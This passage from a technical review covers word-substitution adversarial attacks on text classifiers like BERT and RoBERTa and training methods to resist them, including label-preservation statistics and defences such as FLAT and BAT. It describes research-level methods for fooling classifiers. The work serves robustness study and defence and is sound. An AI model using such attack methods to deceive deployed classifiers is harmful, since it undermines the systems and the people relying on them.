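Chiang and Lee traced the problem to the lists from which attacks pick substitutes. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG News, they collected 30 candidates from three common sources and looked them up in WordNet. The table shows the average number of each kind among the 30.

| Source | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Anything else |
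|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym-adjusted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

A masked language model may fill the gap in "The film was ___" with either "brilliant" or "boring", because both fit equally well. BERT proposed almost as many antonyms as true synonyms, while the adjusted embeddings proposed no antonyms. This helps to explain why so few of the texts attacked with BAE and CLARE kept their labels.

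WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and PWWS doesn't check which sense applies. It might replace "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee found that only 20.2% of 26,600 substitutions PWWS made in AG News texts matched the sense of the original word. The true share may be higher, because software determined the senses and its errors could make a matching substitution look like a mismatch. Chiang and Lee also treat every word outside WordNet's synonym lists as a bad substitute, without asking people, so "anything else" probably includes some words that would have left the label correct.

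Similarity filters don't reliably catch bad substitutions. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the sentence-similarity model that TextFooler uses gave scores about as high as it did for synonyms. Even after they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their minimum at around 0.85 or lower. The models that compute these scores have seldom learned to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, far above BERT-Attack's 0.2, but Hauser and colleagues' workers still gave its substitutions the lowest ratings.

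Better search methods may not make attacks preserve labels more often. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people edited reviews by hand while watching how the classifier's output changed. They needed far less computation than the algorithms, but their texts were no more natural than those from the best attacks and kept the original sentiment no more often.

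### Wrong labels in the training data

The effect of wrong labels on training depends on the attack. If 4% of TextFooler's 7,382 adversarial examples for MR had the wrong label, they would add about 300 errors, or less than 2% of the combined training set. An attack with as many examples but 43% wrong labels would add about 3,200 errors, or 19%. This is consistent with the losses in clean accuracy after training with the masked-model variant of A2T. CLARE fits less well, because training on its AG News examples barely reduced accuracy. Precision measured on short reviews may therefore not apply to news.

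*Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tests the labels by training on them. Adding the attack's output to the training data changed clean accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.8 points. The researchers reasoned that accuracy would have dropped sharply if most of the labels had been wrong. This test is coarse, because the correctly labelled originals stay in the data and can outweigh a moderate number of errors.

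Stricter filters reduce the errors but leave much less to train on. The strict version of TextFooler produced only 825 examples for MR. Because few substitutes passed the filters, it also used fewer queries per attempt, 27 instead of 77 in a test on MR. If these averages include failed attempts, each adversarial example took about 260 queries with the strict filters and 85 without them. For training, the strict filters seem to remove too much. They require the meaning to stay the same, but training only needs the label to stay the same. If TextFooler's labels are about 96% correct on such sentences, the filters discard thousands of usable texts to remove a few hundred bad ones. The case for strict filters is stronger with attacks that use masked language models.

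Precision should also fall during training. An attack succeeds whenever the prediction changes, whether the new prediction is a mistake or is correct because the edit changed the true label. Suppose an attack finds real mistakes on 80% of texts and changes the true label of another 5%. About 6% of its output then has the wrong label. If training reduces the real mistakes to 20% of texts and the 5% stays the same, the share of wrong labels rises to 20%.

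One result from a competition on misinformation detection is at least consistent with this. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human judges found only 7% of the attack's texts to keep the original meaning, 63% to change it and 30% to be nonsense. Nearly all of these texts targeted an adversarially trained RoBERTa model. However, the attack also deletes words and takes others from a masked language model, which alone could explain the low score. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a paper on another attack on misinformation classifiers, reports a similar figure for preserved meaning, 11%, although an automatic measure gave much higher scores.

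### Language models as judges

Researchers now use large language models instead of people to check attacked texts, because the models classify text well. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to check texts from their label-only attack, LBA, and four older attacks. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly. On a measure intended to reveal attacks that succeed only by changing the meaning, LBA's sentences scored 66.2% and those of the other attacks between 60.6% and 66.1%. On AG News, three of the older attacks scored between 75.5% and 82.1%. These scores suggest that many of the texts had lost their labels, but GPT-4o may also have misclassified some that a person would have classified correctly.

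Attacks that leave the original words unchanged preserve the correct label much more often. *S1-Evo* (2026) describes an attack that adds misleading context to a model's input. Three language models, including GPT-5, checked 400 successful attacks from four benchmarks and judged that the original answer was still correct in about 97% of cases. They were asked to decide whether the added text changed the correct answer under the task's rules, not whether it might mislead a model. This result is little evidence about word replacement, which can remove the word the label depends on.

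A developer could have such a judge label every adversarial example, then drop those where its label differs from the original. This would add one run of a large model per example, after an attack that has already run the classifier dozens or hundreds of times. Filtering this way would also drop texts on which the judge makes the same mistake as the classifier, and these may be among the most useful ones to train on.

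## Sensitive words and meaningful words

An adversarial example can have the right label even if the attack edited a word that has nothing to do with the label. In Wang and Culotta's example, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", the word "boring" makes the sentence negative. But "free" often occurs in negative reviews of Kindle books, and it has a weight of −1.41 in their logistic regression. Deleting "free" therefore multiplies the model's odds of "positive" by about four (e^1.41), although the sentence is as negative as before.

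### Two definitions

A word is sensitive if removing or replacing it strongly changes the model's output. For deletion, a natural measure is the importance score that TextFooler uses to rank words, which is the drop in the model's confidence in the correct label when the word is removed. The cutoff for calling a word sensitive is a matter of choice, and an attack doesn't require one because it uses only the ranking.

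A word is meaningful if it helps determine the label a human would give. Wang and Culotta call such a word a causal feature and define it as one that people would expect, all else being equal, to be "a determining factor in assigning a label". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the idea more precise with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity applies to texts that contain the word and have label y. It is the probability that the true label would change if another word that fits the context took its place.
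- The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the probability that putting the word in would make the true label y.

In a movie review, the word "Spielberg" has low necessity and low sufficiency for the sentiment label. The word "not" is often necessary, because removing it can reverse a sentence's meaning, but it is not sufficient, because many positive reviews contain it. Joshi and colleagues argue that a good model has to depend on "not", but never on that word alone. A model's sensitivity to a word is therefore not a fault in itself.

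A word can be meaningful without being necessary to the label. In "a boring, dull book", neither adjective is necessary, because the review stays negative if one is removed. Both still count as meaningful here, because either one is enough to make the review negative.

Crossing the two notions gives four kinds of word:

| | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | "boring" in "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" | "free" in the same sentence |
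| Not sensitive | "good" in "Really good movie" | "was" in "This was a free book…" |

The "good" example also comes from Wang and Culotta. One of their classifiers gave "good" a weight of only +0.231 and "movie" a weight of −0.236, and it labelled "Really good movie" negative.

### The argument that attacks find the wrong words

The word-level precision of an attack is the share of its highly ranked words that are meaningful. One can argue simply that this share must be low. The search scores words only by how the model responds to them, and models use any word that correlates with the label, whether or not it affects the label, so high-scoring words need not be meaningful.

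The first premise is true of the rankings in TextFooler and A2T. Their formulas use the correct label only to select which probability or loss to measure. The attacks' other components check whether a substitute resembles the original word and whether the sentence still reads well, but not whether the word matters for the label. The filters do indirectly exclude some meaningless words, since an attack can't replace a name that isn't in its synonym list. They also exclude any meaningful words that lack close synonyms.

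*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates the second premise with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" would not change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would. A model that learns only which words occur with which labels has no basis for treating the two words differently.

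Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose that half of all positive reviews contain "was great" and the other half "wasn't disappointing", while negative reviews are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". Then "great" and "wasn't" each occur equally often in both classes, but changing either word reverses the label. A bag-of-words model would learn a weight of zero for both words, but BERT could learn the combinations, and its predictions would then depend on each word.

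Eisenstein concludes that separating harmful correlations from the rest requires knowledge about the task, such as that the sentiment of a review shouldn't depend on which actors are in the film. A larger query budget therefore doesn't help, because more queries measure the model's responses more exactly but don't add the missing information about the label.

The conclusion follows, but it shows only that sensitive words *need not* be meaningful. How often they are meaningful depends on the model and the task, so it has to be measured.

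### Classifier weights and human judgements

Wang and Culotta did such a count for logistic regression. They took the words with the largest positive or negative weights and had two students decide which were causal. After a round of training, the students agreed on 96% of the words. The students also marked the causal words in the whole vocabulary, so we can calculate both how many high-weight words are meaningful and how many meaningful words have a high weight.

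| Dataset | High-weight words | Of these, meaningful | Precision | Meaningful words in the vocabulary | Share with a high weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, full reviews | 231 | 65 | 28% | 282 | 23% |
| IMDB, single sentences | 198 | 80 | 40% | 285 | 28% |
| Kindle, single sentences | 194 | 76 | 39% | 264 | 29% |

So most of the words with a large weight were not meaningful, and most of the meaningful words did not have a large weight.

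These figures probably understate the precision of an attack on a modern classifier. The full-review model was trained on only 1,707 reviews, and in a sample that small, many words go with one class by chance. BERT's pretraining already captures a good deal about which words are similar, so it should depend less on these chance associations. The table also counts every word in the vocabulary once, whereas an attack encounters common words far more often than rare ones. The figures also depend on the choice of thresholds (0.4 for full reviews and 1.0 for sentences). An attack that edits only the top one or two words in each text may do better or worse than these averages.

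Wang and Culotta's own search was more precise, returning 32 words for IMDB, of which 27 were meaningful. It compares near-identical sentences with opposite true labels, and an attack does not use this information.

### Single words that change many predictions

There is no comparable count for BERT, but Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, measured how much one inserted word can do. They had noticed that many successful attacks change only a single word. Against BERT on MR, this was true of 49% of TextFooler's adversarial examples and 66% of those from CLARE. On AG News, the shares were 17% and 39%. (Xu and colleagues published a journal version in 2025, with the same main results.)

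They define the flip capability of a word w as

κ(w) = share of correctly classified texts in which w, put in place of some other word, changes the prediction

A word counts as changing the prediction on a text if it does so in at least one position. Calculating κ exactly required trying every word in BERT's vocabulary at every position of every text, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 for MR. 95% of the words in the vocabulary could change the prediction on at least 6.5% of the AG News texts and 12.4% of the MR texts. The top 0.1% could do so on at least 38.7% of the AG News texts and 49.4% of the MR texts.

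An appendix to *Single Word Change is All You Need* examines the ten strongest words for each dataset. On AG News, seven of the ten relate to technology, and "Linux" alone could change the prediction on 49% of the texts. Changing one word to "Linux" doesn't turn a sports report into technology news, so the model must be giving the word far too much weight. On MR, the strongest words are mostly negative ones such as "never". How much of their effect is error is harder to say, because putting "never" into a positive sentence may well make it negative. The measure κ counts every changed prediction, including correct ones.

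Human ratings help to separate sensitive words from meaningful ones. Xu and colleagues built an attack that tries the 50 strongest words in each position of a text and picks the result that scores best for similarity and fluency. Crowdworkers judged that the edited text kept its original label in 87% of ratings for AG News and 93% for MR, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler. So in most of these texts, the model reacted to an edit that didn't change the label. This is good evidence that BERT is sensitive to words that are meaningless in their context, although the sample was only 100 texts per dataset, with two workers per text.

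### Redundant words

The same appendix reports the effect of deleting the strong words from texts that already contain them. A word that has a large effect when an attack inserts it can seem unimportant when an attack deletes it. On AG News, deleting one of the ten words barely affected accuracy. Inserting "Linux" into a sports report has a large effect, but a real article about Linux contains plenty of other words about technology. Deletion did more damage on MR, though accuracy stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words.

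This also matters for meaningful words. Suppose a negative review contains "boring" and "dull", whose weights in the linear model from the first section are −2.592 and −1.881, and everything else adds up to zero.

| Words deleted | Score | Probability of "negative" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.473 | 0.989 | |
| "dull" | −2.592 | 0.930 | 0.058 |
| "boring" | −1.881 | 0.868 | 0.121 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | 0.489 |

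Deleting either word alone has a modest effect because the other keeps the model's confidence high. The two drops add up to 0.179, but deleting both words causes a drop of 0.489. Counting only words with a drop above 0.15 as sensitive would miss both words that make the review negative.

Redundancy can upset the ranking in a neural network, but not in a linear model, where deleting the word with the larger weight always causes the larger drop. Many convolutional networks keep only the strongest response to each pattern. If "boring" and "dull" trigger the same pattern equally strongly, deleting either one changes nothing, and a word like "free" could rank above both. TextFooler never updates its ranking, so "dull" would stay low even though it becomes decisive once "boring" is gone.

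A search can thus go wrong in both directions, by ranking meaningless words too high and by ranking meaningful ones too low.

### Correct predictions for shifting reasons

If the original model depends on the wrong words, adversarial augmentation might correct that dependence or only the predictions. Chen and Ji tried to find out which, using the models from their experiments with repeated retraining. They used integrated gradients to calculate how much each word contributed to a prediction. This method adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text. They then compared the contributions for an original text and its edited version.

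One example is the positive sentence "jacquot's tosca is a treat", in which TextFooler replaced "treat" with "cure". After conventional adversarial augmentation, an LSTM classified both versions correctly. Its most important word was "treat" in the original and "is" in the edited version, so nothing suggests that it had learned anything about "cure". In another example, the attack changed "a very bad sign" to "a very wicked sign". A retrained convolutional network treated "bad" as negative and "wicked" as positive, and misclassified the edited sentence.

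To measure this over whole test sets, Chen and Ji use two consistency scores. Kendall's tau compares the two rankings of the words by importance:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If the first ranking is "boring", "free", "book", "sounded" and the second differs only in having the first two words swapped, five of the six pairs of words are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The other score is the share of the five most important words that the two versions have in common, counting a word and its synonym as the same.

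### Feature-level training

Chen and Ji's method, FLAT (feature-level adversarial training), is meant to make the model treat a word and its substitute alike. It learns an importance score φ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary, and a word's score is the same in every sentence. During training, FLAT masks words at random, keeping each one with probability φ. At test time, the model instead multiplies each word's embedding by its score.

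The training objective is

L_pred + γ · Σ |φ(wᵢ) − φ(w′ᵢ)|

where the sum runs over all the words wᵢ that the attack replaced with w′ᵢ. If "treat" has a score of 0.9 and "cure" a score of 0.4, the pair adds 0.5 to the sum, and training moves the two scores closer together. The term L_pred contains the usual loss on original and edited texts. It also contains a reward, with weight β, for keeping the masks as random as possible. This reward pulls the scores of most words towards 0.5, so that only words that really improve the predictions end up close to 1.

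The table shows the results for BERT when TextFooler was both the training and the test attack. Each cell gives the figures for ordinary training, conventional augmentation and FLAT, in that order.

| Dataset | Accuracy under attack | Kendall's tau | Overlap of the top five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.7%, 5.6%, 12.4% | 0.35, 0.33, 0.44 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.64 |
| IMDB | 3.8%, 23.3%, 28.4% | 0.38, 0.34, 0.46 | 0.33, 0.25, 0.38 |
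| AG News | 11.8%, 30.7%, 32.3% | 0.39, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.53 |
| TREC | 37.6%, 40.0%, 55.0% | 0.44, 0.52, 0.58 | 0.87, 0.89, 0.90 |

(The overlap is high on TREC partly because its questions have only ten words on average.)

On AG News, conventional augmentation raised accuracy under attack by almost 19 points while the word rankings became less consistent. Across four models, four datasets and two attacks, it raised tau in 14 cases, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in six. Predictions can evidently be robust without consistent word rankings. FLAT had a higher tau and higher accuracy under attack than both alternatives in all 32 cases, though its lead in accuracy was sometimes tiny.

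The method also helped against attacks that were not used in training. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy under six such attacks was 2 to 6 points higher than after ordinary training. The gains were much larger for a convolutional network, whose accuracy under PWWS, for example, rose from 8.3% to 42.6%.

An ablation experiment suggests that the smaller differences may not be reliable. On SST-2 under TextFooler, the LSTM reached 17.8% with both extra terms, 10.0% without the penalty on importance scores, 8.2% without the reward for random masks, and 8.4% with neither. With neither term, the method should amount to conventional augmentation, which scored 12.4% in the main experiment. Two nearly equivalent procedures therefore differed by four points, and many of FLAT's advantages over conventional augmentation are smaller than that.

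A more basic limitation is that a model can be consistent without relying on meaningful words. A model that labelled the free-book sentence negative because of "free", and did the same after an attack replaced "boring" with "dull", would score high on both measures. The penalty in FLAT also assumes that the words an attack swaps are equivalent. "Cure" can replace "treat" in a medical text, but calling an opera film a cure is not obviously praise. Because the scores are global, a bad pair like this affects every text that contains either word.

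Chen and Ji also checked whether the words TextFooler replaced most often were the ones with the highest learned importance. They found no strong correlation in the LSTM trained on SST-2. This is only weak support for the argument that attacks pick out the wrong words, since the importance scores also come from the model and no human judged them.

### Explanation scores after A2T training

Yoo and Qi report what looks like evidence on the other side. They conclude that training with A2T makes models more interpretable, based on explanations from LIME. This method perturbs a text many times, records the model's predictions, and fits a small linear model to them, whose weights then serve as importance scores for the words. To grade the explanations, Yoo and Qi deleted the words that LIME ranked highest and measured the average loss of confidence:

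score = average over k of [F_y(x) − F_y(x without its k top words)]

where F_y is the model's confidence in the label y.

| Model | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

A2T raised the score in all six cases, mostly by very little. But the score measures whether LIME has correctly identified the sensitive words, the ones the model uses. If a model relies on "free", a good explanation will include "free", deleting it will lower the model's confidence, and the score will be high. The calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean to a reader.

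It isn't clear that a higher score is better. A model that uses several redundant clues loses little confidence when a few are removed, so it scores low even though it may be the sounder model. RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on all three datasets and scored close to zero. Yoo and Qi take this to mean that RoBERTa may be less interpretable. That is a reasonable reading, but if it is right, the score has little to do with whether a model relies on the right words.

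They also found that A2T training brought BERT's internal vectors for an original text and its adversarially edited version closer together, for all six attacks they tried. Like Chen and Ji's scores, the closeness of these vectors measures consistency.

### Swapping a name under the same label

A better reply to the argument about word-level precision is that attacks do find meaningless words, and that finding them is useful. *CAT* (Luu and Inoue, 2023) illustrates this with the positive sentence "Spielberg's movie is always exciting". Suppose a model calls it positive mainly because of "Spielberg", and replacing the name with "Cameron" changes the prediction to negative. Adding the Cameron sentence to the training data as another positive example should teach the model to pay less attention to the name and more to words like "exciting".

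This works only in part, as the linear model shows. If "Spielberg" has a weight of +1.0, "Cameron" −0.2 and everything else adds up to +0.1, the original sentence scores +1.1 and the edited one −0.1. One training step on the edited sentence, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the weights of "Cameron", "exciting" and all its other words by about 0.05. The weight of "Spielberg" does not fall, and a step on the original sentence, which is also in the training data, raises it by about 0.02. The gap between the two names narrows, but mainly because "Cameron" is becoming positive evidence too.

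Lowering the weight on "Spielberg" requires the opposite case, a negative review of a Cameron film that the model misclassifies as positive when the name is changed to "Spielberg". An attack on texts of both classes should find such reviews. Training on the altered reviews with their original labels then moves the two weights towards each other, and the model ends up treating the two names the same. So the argument is sound as long as the adversarial examples cover both classes.

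Luu and Inoue tested a method based on this idea on two published RoBERTa models, one for deciding whether one sentence follows from another and one for the sentiment of tweets. It has three steps:

1. From the training data, it picks about 1,200 texts on which the model is least certain, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities.
2. It replaces important words one at a time with suggestions from a masked language model until the prediction changes. A substitute must be the same part of speech and have the same polarity (positive, negative or neutral) in a sentiment dictionary.
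3. It trains the model further on the uncertain texts and the edited ones, all with their original labels.

Luu and Inoue call the edited texts "counterfactual explanations". Since the label stays the same, they are adversarial examples in the sense used here.

Accuracy on new texts from the same source rose from 90.0% to 91.4% for sentence pairs and from 74.2% to 77.2% for tweets. On texts edited by the same method, it rose from 9.7% to 15.1% for sentence pairs and from 23.0% to 41.9% for tweets. Accuracy also rose on all ten datasets tested from other sources, by 0.1 to 0.6 points on the four sets of sentence pairs and by 0.5 to 2.7 points on the six sentiment datasets.

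These results are encouraging, but they don't test the argument about names. No experiment measured whether the models' predictions depended less on names after retraining, and the Spielberg sentence is an illustration of what the training data may contain. Luu and Inoue compared the retrained models only with the original ones. They did not train a model on the 1,200 uncertain texts alone, which might have raised accuracy by itself, because choosing uncertain texts is an established way of making training more efficient. They also did not try random swaps in place of those that change the prediction. They picked the best of three learning rates by overall results, which may overstate the method's benefit where the gains are a fraction of a point.

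### When a meaningless word is worth training on

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) provide stronger support for the idea in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*. They applied eight kinds of noise to texts, such as typing errors, doubled punctuation and digits in place of letters, none of which is supposed to affect the label. To measure how readily a model picks up each kind, they randomly gave each training text one of two labels, added the noise to some of the texts with one label, and tested how well the model learned to predict the label from the noise.

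The more readily a model picked up a kind of noise, the more accuracy it lost when the noise appeared in test texts (rank correlations between −0.64 and −0.82 on three datasets). It also gained more from training on noisy texts with their correct labels (0.75 to 0.85). Augmentation thus helped most with the meaningless changes to which the model was most sensitive. The second correlation may arise partly because a model that has lost more accuracy has more to regain, though Zhang and colleagues argue that this is not the full explanation. They used the same noise for training and testing, so they did not test whether training on one kind of noise helps against another.

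Xu and colleagues obtained a similar result with words. Their defence continues training on texts in which one word has been replaced, usually with the word that the gradient suggests will do the most damage. It keeps the original label without checking similarity. For BERT on AG News, this cut the success rate of their single-word attack from 82.7% to 33.7%, compared with 62.7% after training with A2T. Their defence also raised clean accuracy slightly, from 93.7% to 94.3%, and took 1.4 hours of training, compared with 15 for A2T. The comparison favours their defence because it trains on the same kind of edit that the attack makes. Against TextFooler, which may change several words, the success rate fell only from 65.2% to 60.9%.

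This approach suits topic classification because a single word seldom decides what a news item is about. It is riskier for movie reviews. After the same training on MR, the model kept its prediction for an estimated 99.8% of all combinations of a training text and an inserted word. That is too stable for a sentiment classifier, since replacing "good" with "bad" should change some of those predictions.

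An edit to a meaningless word can therefore help or harm training, depending on the label given to the edited sentence. Suppose that in the free-book sentence "free" has a weight of −1.41, "boring" has a weight of −1.0, and everything else adds up to +1.6. The score is −0.81, which is correctly negative. If an attack replaces "free" with a word whose weight is zero, the score becomes +0.60 and the prediction changes to positive. If the label stays negative, a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight of "boring" from −1.0 to about −1.06, so the model relies a little more on the word that matters. If a developer assumed that the edit had reversed the meaning and labelled the new sentence positive, the same step would move the weight to about −0.96, and the model would rely on "boring" a little less. Checking the label against the classifier's prediction would not reveal the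 mistake, because the prediction is also positive.

Low word-level precision is a weak objection to adversarial augmentation, because augmentation keeps the original label and can benefit from replacing words that affect the classifier's prediction but not the correct label. It is a serious objection to using an attack to choose words whose replacement is supposed to change the label.

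## Examples whose label should change

Replacing "boring" with "dull" leaves a negative review negative, but replacing it with "interesting" may well make it positive, so a sentiment classifier should respond only to the second edit. Adversarial augmentation trains the classifier only on edits of the first kind, because every edited text it adds to the training data keeps the original's label. A model can fit these examples by learning which words are synonyms, but it can also fit them by depending less on any single word. The second approach may make it over-invariant, meaning it keeps its prediction even when an edit has changed the true label.

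### Why synonym training may cause over-invariance

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen and colleagues define over-invariance as the mirror image of an ordinary adversarial example. If f is the model and O gives the true label, the two failures are

ordinary adversarial example: f(x̃) ≠ f(x) and O(x̃) = O(x)

over-invariance: f(x̃) = f(x) and O(x̃) ≠ O(x)

They trace the problem to a mismatch between distance and meaning. Suppose a model represents each word as a single number, with "good" at 1.0, "enjoyable" at 0.5 and "bad" at 0.6. Training on swaps of "good" for "enjoyable" teaches the model to give the same answer at 0.5 as at 1.0. The simplest way to do that is to give the same answer everywhere in between, including at "bad". Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room to separate "bad" from "good", and the ordinary training data include negative reviews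 that teach the model to treat "bad" as negative. So whether a classifier becomes over-invariant has to be tested.

### Synonym and antonym attacks on the same models

Chen and colleagues tested it with SAFER, the defence that averages a classifier's outputs over randomly edited copies of a text. SAFER also trains the model on such copies, replacing words with random synonyms at every training step without checking whether the result fools the model.

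They attacked each trained model in two ways. The synonym attack works much like TextFooler. The antonym attack replaces a single word with its opposite from WordNet, and it succeeds if the prediction stays the same. In one example, BERT classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. It still did so, with 97.6% confidence, after the attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of them.

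The table shows the success rates on MNLI and on a set of question pairs from Quora. Chen and colleagues propose BAT as the remedy.

| Model, training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | Quora, synonyms | Quora, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| BERT, A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| BERT, SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| BERT, BAT | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
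| RoBERTa, ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% | 18.9% | 40.5% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 19.8% | 56.8% | 13.0% | 42.4% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% | 4.9% | 46.1% |
| RoBERTa, BAT | 27.5% | 33.0% | 16.9% | 13.0% |

SAFER made both models much more robust to synonyms and more over-invariant on both datasets. For BERT on MNLI, the antonym attack's success rate rose by almost six points, well beyond the variation between three training runs. In two smaller tests with BERT, it rose from 67.8% to 77.2% on MRPC, another paraphrase task, and from 69.9% to 72.1% on SNLI. Smaller training batches also made the model both more robust to synonyms and more over-invariant.

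A2T did not have this effect consistently. It left the antonym figure on MNLI almost unchanged and lowered the figure for BERT on Quora by nearly nine points. Chen and colleagues describe A2T as making models more vulnerable to antonyms, but their results for BERT don't support that. A2T may differ from SAFER because it edits at most 10% of the words and filters its substitutes strictly, whereas SAFER may replace any word, and Chen and colleagues trained with SAFER for 15 epochs. A2T also gave less protection against synonyms, so over-invariance may only appear once training for synonym robustness goes far enough.

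The source of the synonyms may also matter. Chen and colleagues replaced words with neighbours that had a similarity of at least 0.8 in GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings. If nobody had adjusted the embeddings to keep opposites apart, some of the replacements were probably opposites, and training on them under the old label would directly teach the classifier over-invariance.

The antonym figures also include some cases where the model was right not to change its prediction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the weather is great and people should go out and have fun. Changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the sentence implies that they should do something outdoors. The attack needs only one swap that leaves the model's prediction unchanged, so it will often find one that shouldn't change the label. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem, but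 didn't eliminate it, by leaving out pairs whose label an antonym was unlikely to change, such as those in MNLI's neutral class. When they added or deleted negations instead, SAFER increased over-invariance on Quora but made no significant difference on MNLI.

### A contrastive remedy

BAT, short for Balanced Adversarial Training, shows the model both kinds of edit. For each training text x it makes one version with synonyms, x_s, and one with antonyms, x_a. It then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

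λ · max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal vectors for two texts, m is a margin and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the synonym version is at distance 0.2, the antonym version at 0.3 and the margin is 1, the penalty before weighting is 0.9. Training can reduce it by pulling the synonym version closer or pushing the antonym version away. The antonym version never receives a label, because the method assumes only that the edit changed the meaning and doesn't require the new class.

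For BERT on MNLI, BAT cut the antonym attack's success rate from 57.5% to 34.3% with no loss of clean accuracy. It protected less well against synonym attacks than SAFER did. Those attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time with BAT and 10.6% with SAFER. Part of that gap could come from training time, since BAT ran for two or three epochs. The training and test antonyms both came from WordNet, and the results don't show whether BAT helps with other edits that change a label.

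### Counterfactual examples from antonyms

Counterfactual augmentation goes further and gives the edited text its new label. A counterfactual example is a text with a minimal edit that changes its true label. Training on both the original and the edited text should teach the model what changed the label.

Suppose the logistic regression from the first section gives a negative review a probability of 0.3 of being positive, and gives its positive counterfactual 0.6. For a word that appears in both texts, the slope is 0.3 from the original and −0.4 from the counterfactual. These nearly cancel, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the word's weight rises by only 0.01. The replaced word appears only in the original, so its weight falls by 0.03, and the weight of its opposite, which appears only in the counterfactual, rises by 0.04. Training on the pair therefore mostly changes the weights of the words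 that differ, whereas a training step on an adversarial example spreads the correction over the whole text.

Wang and Culotta generate such pairs automatically, without asking a classifier which edits change its prediction:

1. They train a logistic regression and take the words with large weights as candidates.
2. They remove a candidate from a text that contains it and look for the most similar text with the opposite label, after removing a candidate from that text too. "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book" with a similarity of 0.977, as measured by BERT's internal vectors.
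3. They keep each candidate whose closest opposite match scores above 0.95.
4. They look up antonyms for the remaining words and accept only those whose weights have the opposite sign. If a word has no suitable antonym, they try the antonyms of its synonyms.
5. They replace every selected word in a training text with an antonym and reverse the label.
6. They train a new classifier on the original and generated texts together.

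As the previous section noted, comparing texts with opposite true labels makes this selection far more precise than ranking words by weight.

Wang and Culotta tested the classifiers on ordinary reviews and on reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. The table shows accuracy on each set, in that order.

| Source of the added counterfactuals | IMDB, full reviews | IMDB, sentences | Kindle, sentences |
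|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6%, 61.5% | 71.1%, 60.5% | 88.8%, 51.4% |
| Words found automatically | 74.2%, 74.4% | 68.5%, 66.0% | 86.6%, 62.4% |
| Words people chose from those with large weights | 76.0%, 81.8% | 67.9%, 69.6% | 88.2%, 66.2% |
| Words people chose from the whole vocabulary | 77.3%, 85.7% | 68.5%, 72.6% | 75.2%, 72.0% |
| Texts written by people | 81.8%, 86.9% | 70.5%, 76.2% | – |

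The headline gains of 12 to 25 points on edited reviews are in the fourth row, where people had marked the meaningful words in the whole vocabulary. The fully automatic method gained 5.5 to 13 points. An LSTM showed the same pattern, though with full IMDB reviews the automatic method gained only 3.7 points on edited reviews and lost 12 on ordinary ones.

Wang and Culotta state in their introduction that about 50 human-chosen words gave accuracy comparable to that from 1,700 human-written counterfactuals, but their results show the gains leveling off nearer to 100 words. Accuracy was comparable only on edited reviews. On ordinary full-length reviews, the classifier using all 282 words still scored 4.5 points lower than the one trained on human-written counterfactuals.

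The quality of the generated texts seems a more likely cause of the drop in performance on ordinary reviews than Wang and Culotta's explanation, which is that the model relies less on correlations that still hold there. The human-written counterfactuals should weaken the same correlations, yet they barely reduce performance on those reviews. A larger training set doesn't explain the gains, because most of them remained when Wang and Culotta cut the combined data back to its original size.

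### Meaningful words that the edit leaves alone

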